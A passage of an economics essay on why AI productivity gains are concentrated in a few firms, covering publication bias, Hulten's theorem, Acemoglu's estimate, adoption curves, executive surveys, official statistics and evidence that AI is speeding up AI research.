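Laboratory experiments are usually small, and their tasks are often short, self-contained and well suited to AI, which could produce larger effects in small studies even if no results were withheld. But bias remains possible. Studies that Maier and colleagues rated as less prone to bias averaged 0.08, against 0.50 for the others, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.089). Trim-and-fill is also unreliable when studies differ as much as these do. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, estimate an average gain of 17% across many kinds of work, and they too find some evidence of larger effects in experiments than in observational studies.

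Publication bias appears to be less of a problem in neighbouring fields. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated analysis of AI in mathematics learning, puts the probability of publication bias at 27%, which is weak evidence against it. Carbonara (2025) reports that recent meta-analyses of AI's effects on employment and wages found no robust sign of it. But these studies measure outcomes other than productivity, and software companies have less to gain from favourable results on them.

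*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) warns that positive results may be more likely to be published, particularly when a tool's vendor ran the study. METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down is an exception, and it became one of the most quoted results in the field, which suggests that surprising failures do get attention. The results most likely to go unpublished are probably the dull ones, such as a tool that saved 3% of people's time or made no measurable difference.

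If so, experiments lead managers and forecasters to expect too much from AI in an ordinary workplace. The small gains at most companies would then look more puzzling than they are, because an expected effect of 0.19 standard deviations leaves much less to explain than one of 0.73. Inflated expectations wouldn't make a few companies look far ahead of the rest.

### Disclosures that would help

Before starting a test, a company could register with an independent body which offices will get the AI tool, which similar offices won't, and what it will measure and when. It would then publish the result whatever it is. Drug companies already register clinical trials for this reason. If a representative 100 of the 1,000 firms in the example did this, about five would report large gains, and readers would also see the other 95 results.

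Firms that expect to do well might be more willing to register, so vendors should help choose who takes part. OpenAI could pick 400 of its million business customers at random and pay outside researchers to measure their results. If 10% had gained, the estimate would probably be within three percentage points of the truth, provided most of the 400 agreed. The researchers would have to publish the number that refused, because a study of 80 willing customers would have much of the same self-selection problem.

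Companies that want to protect an advantage could report their results confidentially to a statistical agency, which would publish only totals. For listed companies, researchers could already gather some of this evidence by taking every firm whose executives forecast a productivity gain from AI in 2023 and checking whether the same executives reported one on later calls. They would also treat a firm's silence about its earlier forecast as evidence.

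Journals could accept experiments based on their design, before anyone knows the results. If those experiments found gains as large as those in the rest of the literature, publication bias would be a minor problem. If they found much smaller gains, the difference would show roughly how large the bias is.

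## What do uneven gains imply for forecasts of national productivity?

A national productivity forecast has to combine millions of firms, most of which report no gains from AI while a few report large ones. How much those few affect the national figure depends mainly on their size.

### Adding up the firms

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 how to do the adding for total factor productivity (TFP). His theorem is

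growth of national TFP ≈ sum over all firms of (firm's sales ÷ GDP) × (growth of firm's TFP)

If a retailer's sales equal 2% of GDP and it becomes 5% more efficient, national TFP rises by 0.02 × 5% = 0.1%. Fruits and Stout (2026) explain in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* that a firm's importance depends on its relative size, not on how complicated its links with other firms are.

The weights add up to more than one because firms sell to each other. Suppose a mill sells $60 of flour to a baker, who turns it into $100 of bread, which is all of GDP. The mill's weight is 0.6 and the baker's is 1.0. If both become 1% more efficient, the country gets 1.6% more bread, since the baker makes more from each sack of flour and also has more flour.

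Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. If an industry that accounts for 2% of GDP becomes ten times as productive, the effect on national output depends on how customers respond to lower prices. If they buy enough more to keep the industry's share of spending at 2%, output rises by about 4.7%. If they buy only as much as before, the country saves nine-tenths of the industry's former cost, and output rises by 1.8%. The formula therefore works well for gains of a few per cent and less well for forecasts in which AI transforms an industry.

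### When the leading adopters are large

In the example of 100 AI users, six firms gained 10%, 31 gained 1% and the rest gained nothing. If the firms don't sell to each other and their workforces stay the same, each firm's gain is weighted by its share of total output, for both labour productivity and TFP. The combined gain therefore depends heavily on how much of that output the six firms produce.

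| Size of each leading firm | Leaders' share of output | Gain for all 100 firms together | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the others' | 0.6% | 0.39% | 0 |
| The same as the others' | 6% | 0.91% | 0 |
| Ten times the others' | 39% | 4.1% | 0 |

In the last row, the six leaders produce 60 units of output and the others produce 94, so the gain is (60 × 10% + 31 × 1%) ÷ 154, or 4.1%. A survey that reported only the share of firms with large gains would give 6% in all three cases.

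*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) argues that the individual fortunes of the 100 largest US companies explain about a third of the fluctuations in national output growth. If a country had a million equal-sized firms, and each firm's output typically varied by 12% independently of the others, most of the variation would cancel out and total output would vary by only about 0.01%. But if one firm produces 5% of the country's output, a 12% swing there moves the total by 0.6%. A few very large firms that learn to use AI well could therefore raise national productivity before most managers noticed any change.

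So far there is little sign that this has happened. If the leading adopters were mostly large firms, weighting the survey answers by firm size would raise the average gain sharply. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, weighting leaves the 2025 gain unchanged and raises the gain expected for 2026 only from 1.8% to 1.9%. But this test may miss gains at the very largest firms, which are the ones Gabaix's argument is about. Baslandze and colleagues cap the size of the largest firms in the weights they describe for their employment estimates, to limit noise. If they did the same for productivity, a big gain at a few giants would barely change the average.

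Firm size may matter more from now on. In the same survey, the implied productivity gain expected for 2026 is 1.6% at firms with fewer than 500 employees and 2.4% at larger ones.

### When workers and sales move

National productivity can also rise without any firm improving, if workers move to firms that produce more per head. Suppose the six leading firms employ 6% of workers and produced 50% more per worker than the others before AI. AI's direct effect raises average output per worker by 1.2%. If the leaders then grow to employ 12% of workers, and each newcomer produces as much as the leaders' existing staff, the total rise is 4.9%, most of it from the movement of workers rather than from the AI tools.

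That is an upper limit. A worker who joins a leading firm doesn't bring along more machines or customers, so the firm's hundredth new hire will probably add less than its average employee. If an extra worker were worth the same everywhere, moving workers between firms would add nothing, which is why Hulten's formula has no term for it. This movement also comes to an end. According to a speech published by the Chicago Fed (2025), new firms with higher productivity likewise raise the national level once but don't keep raising the growth rate. A forecaster who projected a decade of growth from two good years caused by such a shift would be badly wrong.

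It also isn't clear that workers are moving to where the productivity gains are largest. The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% at large firms in 2026 and to raise it very slightly at small ones. Their answers imply half a million job losses, about three-quarters of them in finance and high-skill services, where they also expect the largest productivity gains.

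When a company uses AI to produce the same output with fewer workers, the effect on national output and productivity depends on whether the displaced workers find other jobs and how much they produce there. If a bank's 100 employees each produce $150,000 a year and AI lets 90 of them do all the work, the bank's output per worker rises by 11%. If the other ten find jobs producing $100,000 each, the original 100 people together produce $16 million instead of $15 million, a gain of 6.7%. If the ten find no work, total output stays at $15 million, although output per employed worker is still up 11%. Productivity can therefore rise without national income rising, so a forecast of productivity can't be used as a forecast of national income.

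Sales can also move between firms, which makes the survey averages harder to use. Baslandze and colleagues found larger gains at firms that prioritised using AI to reach and serve customers. If a hotel uses AI to win bookings from a competitor, its revenue per employee rises and the competitor's falls by about as much. The first hotel's executive will credit AI with the gain, but the competitor's executive may never connect the lost bookings with another firm's software, and will answer "no impact". The survey average then includes the gain but not the loss. Nobody has measured how common this is, but the averages could overstate AI's contribution to national output even if every executive answers honestly.

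### Acemoglu's calculation

Surveys measure only past changes in productivity or the changes managers expect. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu instead applied Hulten's theorem to tasks to estimate how much AI could add to US TFP over ten years. The calculation has four steps.

1. Tasks that AI could do or speed up make up about 19.9% of the economy's work, measured by value.
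2. Firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years. That is 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6% of all work.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of those tasks by about 27%. Labour is a little over half of the total cost (about 53.5%), so the total cost falls by 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4%.
4. The gain in TFP is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66% over the whole ten years.

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. If firms add equipment in step with that gain, labour productivity rises by about 0.9% over the same period. The 0.66% is an upper estimate because the experiments behind it covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, where someone can quickly check whether the answer is right. Allowing for harder tasks, which depend on judgment and context, lowers the estimate to about 0.53%.

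This arithmetic gives the same national figure whether or not the gains are even. Suppose firms that produce 23% of output use AI for every task it can help with, and all the others don't use it. The users gain 0.199 × 14.4%, or 2.9%, the rest gain nothing, and the national figure is still 0.66%. Acemoglu's 23% can therefore represent 23% of those tasks at every firm or all of them at firms that produce 23% of output. If the gains later spread to all the other firms, the national figure would rise to 2.9%.

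The result is sensitive to the share of tasks and to the saving. The table varies these two inputs and keeps Acemoglu's 19.9% and 53.5% fixed.

| Share of suitable tasks for which firms use AI | Labour cost falls 27% | Labour cost falls 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.66% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| 100% | 2.9% | 5.3% |

Both inputs are probably too low by now. Acemoglu took the 23% from a study that estimated how much of the work computer vision could do was worth automating at the prices of the time. The 27% is an average from a writing experiment with ChatGPT in early 2023 and a study of customer-support agents who began using an older AI assistant in 2020 and 2021. AI has since become much cheaper and more capable. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Carollo, Crane and colleagues on the Federal Reserve Board's economics staff, cites an estimate that improved algorithms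 make models about three times more efficient every year. A task that wasn't worth automating in 2023 may well be worth automating at a small fraction of the price. Acemoglu also leaves out AI's possible effects on scientific research, which Carollo and colleagues think it is already speeding up.

There is also a reason to err in the other direction. The 27% measures how much faster people did one kind of task. In ordinary jobs, the saved time often goes into checking the output or into other work of uncertain value, as the Danish surveys found. An economist who raises the first number because models are better should ask whether the 27% holds across whole jobs.

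### Forecasts that assume the gains spread further

Higher forecasts mostly come from economists who expect AI to reach more of the economy's work. Alex Arnon and Kent Smetters of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, have a mid-range forecast. According to Fruits and Stout, they assume that AI affects about 10% of GDP in the short run and 15% over two decades, and that it cuts labour costs by 25% at first and perhaps 40% later. Applying Acemoglu's last two steps to those numbers gives a productivity gain of 1.3% in the short run and 3.2% after two decades.

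Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs are far more optimistic. They estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years, or about 16% in all. To get a gain that large from Acemoglu's inputs, every firm would have to use AI for all of the suitable 19.9% of work, and AI would have to do that work with almost no human labour. Briggs and Kodnani therefore have to assume that AI helps with a much wider range of tasks. They count their ten years from when adoption is widespread, so they don't forecast when the gains will begin.

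The newest forecast comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers. In July 2026 he told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that he expects US labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, rather than the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. He said that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot, most haven't used it on any scale, and some have become less productive for now because they hired people to experiment with it. He expects the last two groups to catch up, even if the models never improve again.

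Furman thinks AI may have added about 0.5% to productivity in total since 2019. As a rough calculation, if that came entirely from a tenth of firms, of average size, each gained about 5%. If every other firm caught up over ten years, productivity would rise by about another 4.5%, or less than half a point a year. An extra point a year for a decade needs more than twice that. So if AI is to supply most of Furman's extra growth, the leading adopters will have to make further gains while the others catch up. Furman didn't say that AI would supply all of that growth.

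### What executives expect

Executives also expect a sharp acceleration.

| Survey | Gain credited to AI so far | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | 0.29% over three years | 1.4% over the next three years |
| Baslandze and colleagues, United States | 0.6% in 2025 | 1.8% in 2026 |

The 1.4% is the wrong figure for a US forecast, because it averages four countries in proportion to the number of answers from each. American executives expected 2.3% over three years, British executives 1.9%, and German and Australian executives 0.9%. Even the 2.3% is hard to reconcile with the other survey of Americans. If firms gained 1.8% in 2026 alone, they would have only about half a point left to gain in the following two years. The questions and the executives differed between the two surveys, but the choice of survey changes the predicted boost from about 0.75 points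 a year to nearly two.

Executives in the four-country survey expect the gains to remain uneven. Over the next three years, 60% predicted no effect at their own firm, compared with 89% who saw none over the past three, so the median firm would still gain nothing. Another 25% expected a gain below 5%, and 12% expected a larger one. On the scale that Yotzov and colleagues used for past gains, that 12% would account for about three-fifths of all gains.

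There are reasons to take these forecasts seriously. Yotzov and colleagues found that their panels' predictions of sales and employment closely matched the outcomes a year later. But predicting next year's sales mostly requires knowing the business, while predicting AI's effect requires knowing what the technology will do. Expectations have also changed over time. In early 2025, British executives expected a gain of 1.5% over three years, and by the turn of the year they expected 1.9%. American employees, who were asked the same questions, expected 0.9%, well under half of what American executives expected.

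I would put more weight on the direction of these answers than on their size.

 

### What the official figures show

US labour productivity is growing quickly. Output per hour outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.2% over the three months, according to the latest Bureau of Labor Statistics figures (Reuters, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026). The Bureau had first estimated the annualised rate at 3.6%. Growth over the year was 2.4%, which is a better guide because the quarterly figures vary a lot.

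The revision shows how hard it is to detect AI's effect in these statistics. The first estimate of growth over the year, in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*, was 0.3 percentage points below the revised figure. That difference is as large as the entire gain that executives in the four-country survey credited to AI over three years. In March 2026, the BLS also raised its estimate of average annual growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%, mainly because it found that people had worked fewer hours than it had thought.

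Economists credit AI with only a small part of the growth. Furman's estimate of AI's contribution is 0.5%, compared with a total rise in productivity of about 14% since the end of 2019, at his average of 2.1% a year. At 1.5% a year, the total would have been about 10%, so AI would explain roughly an eighth of the extra four points. Carollo and colleagues also judge AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far, and think the recent pickup mostly reflects things that came before generative AI spread. Syverson (2026) writes that nobody can yet be certain whether AI is affecting the whole economy, because AI is so new and the measurements are so imprecise.

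Much of the rest has more ordinary causes. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the improvement to investment and to heavier use of equipment and labour. A restaurant that fills its empty tables produces more per hour with the same kitchen and staff, but that gain ends once the tables are full. Forecasters should not expect growth from heavier use to continue.

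Labour productivity and TFP have also moved in opposite directions, as Fortune (2026) reported in May. This can happen when companies invest heavily. If extra capital alone adds 2.4 points to labour productivity, which then grows by only 2%, TFP must have fallen by 0.4%. Ilian Mihov, an economist at INSEAD, told Yicai in July, before the strong third quarter, that by his calculations TFP growth had turned negative in 2026, and that the growth of 2024 and 2025 hadn't come from TFP either. If companies are building know-how that the accounts leave out, as the J-curve implies, measured TFP is too low for now.

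The national figures are therefore consistent with either a small or a moderate AI effect. If AI adds 0.1% a year, as the four-country survey implies, it accounts for about a twenty-fifth of the 2.4% growth. If it adds 0.6%, as Baslandze and colleagues found for 2025, it accounts for a quarter. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) points to much faster growth in that sector, but the sector sells AI as well as using it.

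### Which way a forecast errs

Forecasts extrapolated from the leading adopters will nearly always be too high, and those extrapolated from the median firm will usually be too low. The size of each error depends on why the gains are concentrated. The table uses the same 100 firms of equal size, where the leaders report a 10% gain and the median firm reports none. The assumptions in the second column are invented to show how the errors differ.

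| Explanation | What is true of the 100 firms | Eventual mean gain | Forecasting from the leaders (10%) | Forecasting from the median (0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary investment | Half of the other 94 eventually match the leaders | 5.5% | Nearly twice too high | Far too low |
| Bottlenecks | A better AI system clears the slow step at 20 more firms | 2.8% | Over three times too high | Too low |
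| Selection, with real gains | Only the six well-run firms ever gain 10% | 0.91% | 11 times too high | Slightly too low |
| Selection, with misplaced credit | The six really gained 3% and the others nothing | 0.18% | Over 50 times too high | Almost right |
| Measurement error | The 63 firms gained 0.5% without noticing | 1.2% | 8 times too high | Too low |
| Selective reporting | Only three firms are leaders, and they answer surveys more readily | 0.6% | 16 times too high | Slightly too low |

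If AI gains depend on complementary investment, their timing matters as much as their final size. The median firm's gain is the better guide for the first few years, because most firms are still paying for changes that haven't produced anything. A forecaster who relies on the median for a decade misses most of the gain. If bottlenecks limit the gains instead, the mean could stay flat for years and jump when a better model arrives, so past growth is a poor guide whether it was slow or fast.

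These figures would change if the leaders were large. If real gains were confined to six firms, each ten times the size of the others, the national gain would be 4.1%, and a forecast based on the median would have a large error. Selection makes this more likely, since firms that were already ahead tend to be big. The best available guide is therefore the average weighted by size, which for the United States is currently between about 0.1% and 0.6% a year. The evidence from earlier sections favours a mixture of investment, bottlenecks and real selection over pure illusion, so this average will probably rise, but by much less than the leaders' results suggest.

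Central bankers have to choose between these forecasts now. In November 2026, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh described a favourable scenario in which AI raises productivity while the country stays close to full employment (EconoTimes, *Warsh Says AI Could Lift U.S. Growth but Warns of Economic Risks*, 2026). At the same conference, technology executives, who run some of the firms most likely to be ahead in adopting AI, told him about major productivity gains (Brown, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*, 2026).

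If productivity grows by 2.5% a year, employers can raise pay by 4.5% while labour costs per unit rise by only 2%. If productivity grows by 1.5%, the same pay rises increase those costs by 3%, and prices are likely to follow. Mihov thinks it would be too optimistic to cut interest rates in the hope of an AI miracle. A central bank that judged productivity by the median firm would instead risk keeping rates too high and holding back an economy that had room to grow.

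## What do uneven gains imply for forecasts of when work will be automated?

Forecasters often mean different things by the date when work will be automated. For the job of matching a company's bank statements to its books, they could be predicting when an AI system will be able to do it, when the first firms will later hand it over to AI, or when most firms will eventually have done so. If AI's gains stay with a few adopters, most firms could hand over the job many years after the first ones do, however quickly AI improves.

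In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk published by the World Bank, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with an example from law. An AI company creates a new language model, somebody builds it into a legal research tool, and law firms then adopt the tool in large numbers.

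### Why firms wait after AI can do a task

Much of the evidence on what AI can do comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its first paper on the subject, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. Few firms would hand over work on those terms, because somebody has to find out which half went wrong. If a task takes a person T hours, checking the AI's work takes c hours, and the AI succeeds with probability p, then the firm should expect to spend

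c + (1 − p) × T

hours of staff time on each task it hands over. The table shows the result for a ten-hour task.

| | Checking takes 2 hours | Checking takes 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds half the time | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| AI succeeds 90% of the time | 3 hours | 7 hours |

Handing the task over saves time only if c is less than p × T. A software team whose automatic tests expose a faulty program in minutes can therefore hand over work years before an auditor who has to reread every document, even if both use the same AI. The formula assumes that the check catches every mistake. Where it misses costly ones, firms will want a higher success rate before handing over the work.

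### How long most firms take to follow

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. It assumes that firms learn from those that went before them, so the number of new users depends both on how many firms there are to copy and on how many have yet to start:

change in share per year = r × share × (1 − share)

Here r is the growth rate. If 6% of firms have reached some stage and r is 0.3, the share at first rises by 0.3 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 1.7 percentage points a year. At 50% it rises by 7.5 points a year, and then it slows again as fewer firms remain. Solving the equation gives the time to get from 6% to 50%:

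years = ln(0.94 / 0.06) / r = 2.75 / r

| Growth rate | Share after one year | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (electric motors in US factories) | 6.8% | 20 | 35 |
| 0.3 | 7.9% | 9 | 16 |
| 0.53 (use of AI by US firms, 2023–2025) | 9.8% | 5 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 11.4% | 4 | 7 |

The 6% starting point is the share of high performers in McKinsey's survey, which was the same in 2025 and 2026. It should have risen to about 8% at a growth rate of 0.3, or about 11% at 0.7, so neither rate fits. The survey is small enough to have missed a rise of 1.5 points, but that rise would imply a growth rate of only about 0.24, and the share would then take more than 11 years to reach 50%.

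AI use has spread much faster than gains from it. Under the Census Bureau's old question, the share of US firms that used AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, a growth rate of roughly 0.53. Large gains have not followed so far, but a forecaster who assumed they would spread at the same pace would expect half of all firms to have them within about five years.

The curve also assumes that every firm eventually gets there. If weak management or slow steps that AI can't speed up permanently exclude 40% of firms, the share can never pass 60%, and reaching 50% at a growth rate of 0.3 takes nearly 13 years instead of nine.

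Half of all firms is also very different from half of all work, because the 0.9% of US firms with at least 250 employees employ most of the country's workers. Forecasters need to specify whether they are counting firms or work.

Electrification is the usual historical comparison. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first public power stations opened, and only slightly more than half in the early 1920s. On a logistic curve, that is a growth rate of about 0.14 a year. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor but kept the overhead shafts and belts that carried power to the machines, and they gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings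 and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Many owners put this off until their old buildings wore out.

Firms have adopted AI several times faster than factories adopted electric motors, since a chatbot subscription doesn't require a new building. The comparison fits productivity gains better than it fits adoption. If most of the gains depend on redesigning work around AI, firms have to give up procedures that still function, much as factory owners had to give up usable buildings.

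### Are the other firms catching up?

The best reason to expect late adopters to catch up quickly is that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen rapidly. They can buy what the leaders had a year ago for much less than the leaders paid.

Late adopters also don't need much money up front. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, most AI spending goes on subscriptions and other running costs, which a firm can start or stop at short notice. The median small firm expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, more than the $258 at the median large firm. Small firms don't seem to be priced out, as they would be if each needed a large investment such as its own power station.

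A price cut helps a firm catch up only if price was holding it back. Executives' main reasons for not investing in AI included immature technology, untrained staff, privacy concerns and doubts about what AI can do, most of which cheaper AI does little to address. Lower prices also help the leaders. In McKinsey's survey, high performers were about three times as likely as other respondents to report that cost had limited their use of coding agents, so they may be the first to use more when prices fall. Michael Chui, who worked on the survey, notes in Tinkoff and colleagues that companies' consumption of tokens, the chunks of text by which AI sellers charge, has grown faster than the price per token has fallen.

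The same survey gives direct evidence that the gap is widening. The share of organisations scaling AI agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with at least $1 billion in revenue, while it stayed at 22% among smaller ones. The rise among large organisations corresponds to a logistic growth rate of about 0.6 a year, which would take them past 50% early in 2027 if it continued. With about 1,000 smaller organisations in the 2026 sample, the survey could have missed a rise of about three points among them, but even that would be a growth rate below 0.2.

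One year is a short record, and large organisations may be the first to find agents useful because they have more repetitive work and more engineers. Smaller firms might then adopt agents quickly once ordinary accounting or booking software includes them. Research on the years before ChatGPT is less encouraging. Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal found in *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), a study for the OECD, that the most productive firms in each industry worldwide kept improving while the others fell further behind. The gap remained after they allowed for differences in capital and pricing power, and they suggested that know-how had begun to spread more slowly from the leaders to other firms.

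Cloud computing arrived during those years and, like AI, let small firms rent what large ones had to build. Cheap rental was evidently not enough to close the gap. Based on this evidence, access to AI will probably keep spreading quickly while large gains spread much more slowly.

### Forecasts of job cuts and what happened

Managers' own forecasts are the easiest to check. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 14% of respondents said AI had shrunk their workforce, compared with the 32% who had expected this a year earlier. Two-thirds reported little or no change. The two samples were not identical, but the 552 people who answered in both years showed the same pattern.

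The surveys were slightly less than a year apart, since the first ran from late June to late July and the second from early May to early June. If cuts had continued at the same pace for the remaining weeks, the 14% might have become 17%, still only about half of what respondents had predicted. Respondents also overestimated in every business function McKinsey asked about.

Now 39% of respondents expect cuts over the coming year. If they are as wrong as last year's respondents were, about 17% will report cuts in 2027. That would still be more than this year, so a forecaster can reasonably expect fewer cuts than respondents predict without ignoring the rise in their predictions.

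Job cuts are a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over, since a firm can automate a task and keep the person who used to do it. When Baslandze and colleagues asked finance executives which roles AI would replace, 44% described some replacement and 50% said there would be none. Yet the executives' numerical answers implied that total US employment would fall by less than 0.4% in 2026. A forecaster would date automation too late by relying on layoffs and too early by relying on executives' announcements.

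### AI that speeds up AI research

Some forecasts don't depend on AI spreading across many firms. If AI speeds up AI research, better models arrive sooner and speed up the research further. This requires large gains only in a few laboratories, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The lack of gains at most firms would then be no reason to expect AI capabilities to arrive later.

METR's latest measurements, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time of the 50% time horizon at about 3.6 months for the kinds of work AI R&D involves. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. At that pace, the horizon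 would grow tenfold in a year, reaching about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

That extrapolation has several weak points. METR (2026) noted in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest, and that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes early progress look faster than it was, but it casts less doubt on growth beyond 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily with length.

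Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choices about what to investigate next can't be checked automatically either, and laboratories would have to automate them before they could do without human researchers.

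Horizons estimated from real workplace tasks are also much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI with horizons extrapolated from METR's tests. At an 80% success rate, his numbers imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

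Some of that difference may come from the tasks. If more than a fifth of employees' requests are impossible or too vague to fulfil, no model can succeed 80% of the time. Naam acknowledges this objection. He also calculated the extrapolated horizons by converting scores on a broad index of AI ability; METR did not measure them directly. Still, an error large enough to remove a 33-fold gap seems unlikely. A firm deciding which work to hand over to AI will also care more about how it handles the firm's own messy requests than about how it does on well-specified tests.

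Forecasts of task length have at least been closer than forecasts of layoffs. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* records a prediction from early 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range from 15 to 40. Within about a month, METR had estimated 12 hours for a new model, and the forecaster decided the prediction was too low. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the original prediction, though METR has changed the tasks since.

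### The faster fall in pretraining loss

The other striking measurement concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers measure its errors as loss or perplexity, and lower is better for both. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between, so a perplexity of two is the uncertainty of a coin toss.

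OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Using these figures, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the natural logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

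AI may have caused this, but a backlog of human research could also explain it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the rapid fall should slow when the backlog runs out. OpenAI's next few models should show whether it does.

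Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Broader measures of ability show no such break at OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Until somebody tests that suggestion, a forecaster can't use a fall in loss to predict when AI will be able to do a given job.

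### How much faster the research is going

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from one company, Anthropic, which METR spent months examining. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), summarises the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that the abilities of Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

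Outsiders can't check the central claim, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Another possible explanation for the speedup doesn't involve AI accelerating research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's doubling came a year or so later. If the same change in training caused both, Anthropic's progress sped up once and there is no feedback loop to extrapolate.

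METR's reading has large implications if it is right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, starts with a doubling of overall progress and works back to the gain in researchers' work behind it.

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If computing power grows at its old pace and overall progress doubles, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
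2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so a rise of two to three times takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, which agrees surprisingly well. The agreement isn't strong evidence, because programmers judged their own speed badly in METR's 2025 trial. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

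The second step assumes that researchers can keep substituting their own effort for computing power indefinitely. The formula that Demirer and colleagues used for software releases can relax that assumption. The table shows how many times as fast methods improve at different elasticities of substitution (σ), with computing power held fixed and given the same weight as labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
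|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| σ = 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If methods are improving two to three times as fast, the bottom row is already close to impossible. The first two rows are hard to tell apart today but differ enormously later. Tom Davidson (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks METR's findings rule out the strictest forms of the bottleneck argument, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. He has become much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating.

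### Two schools of forecasters

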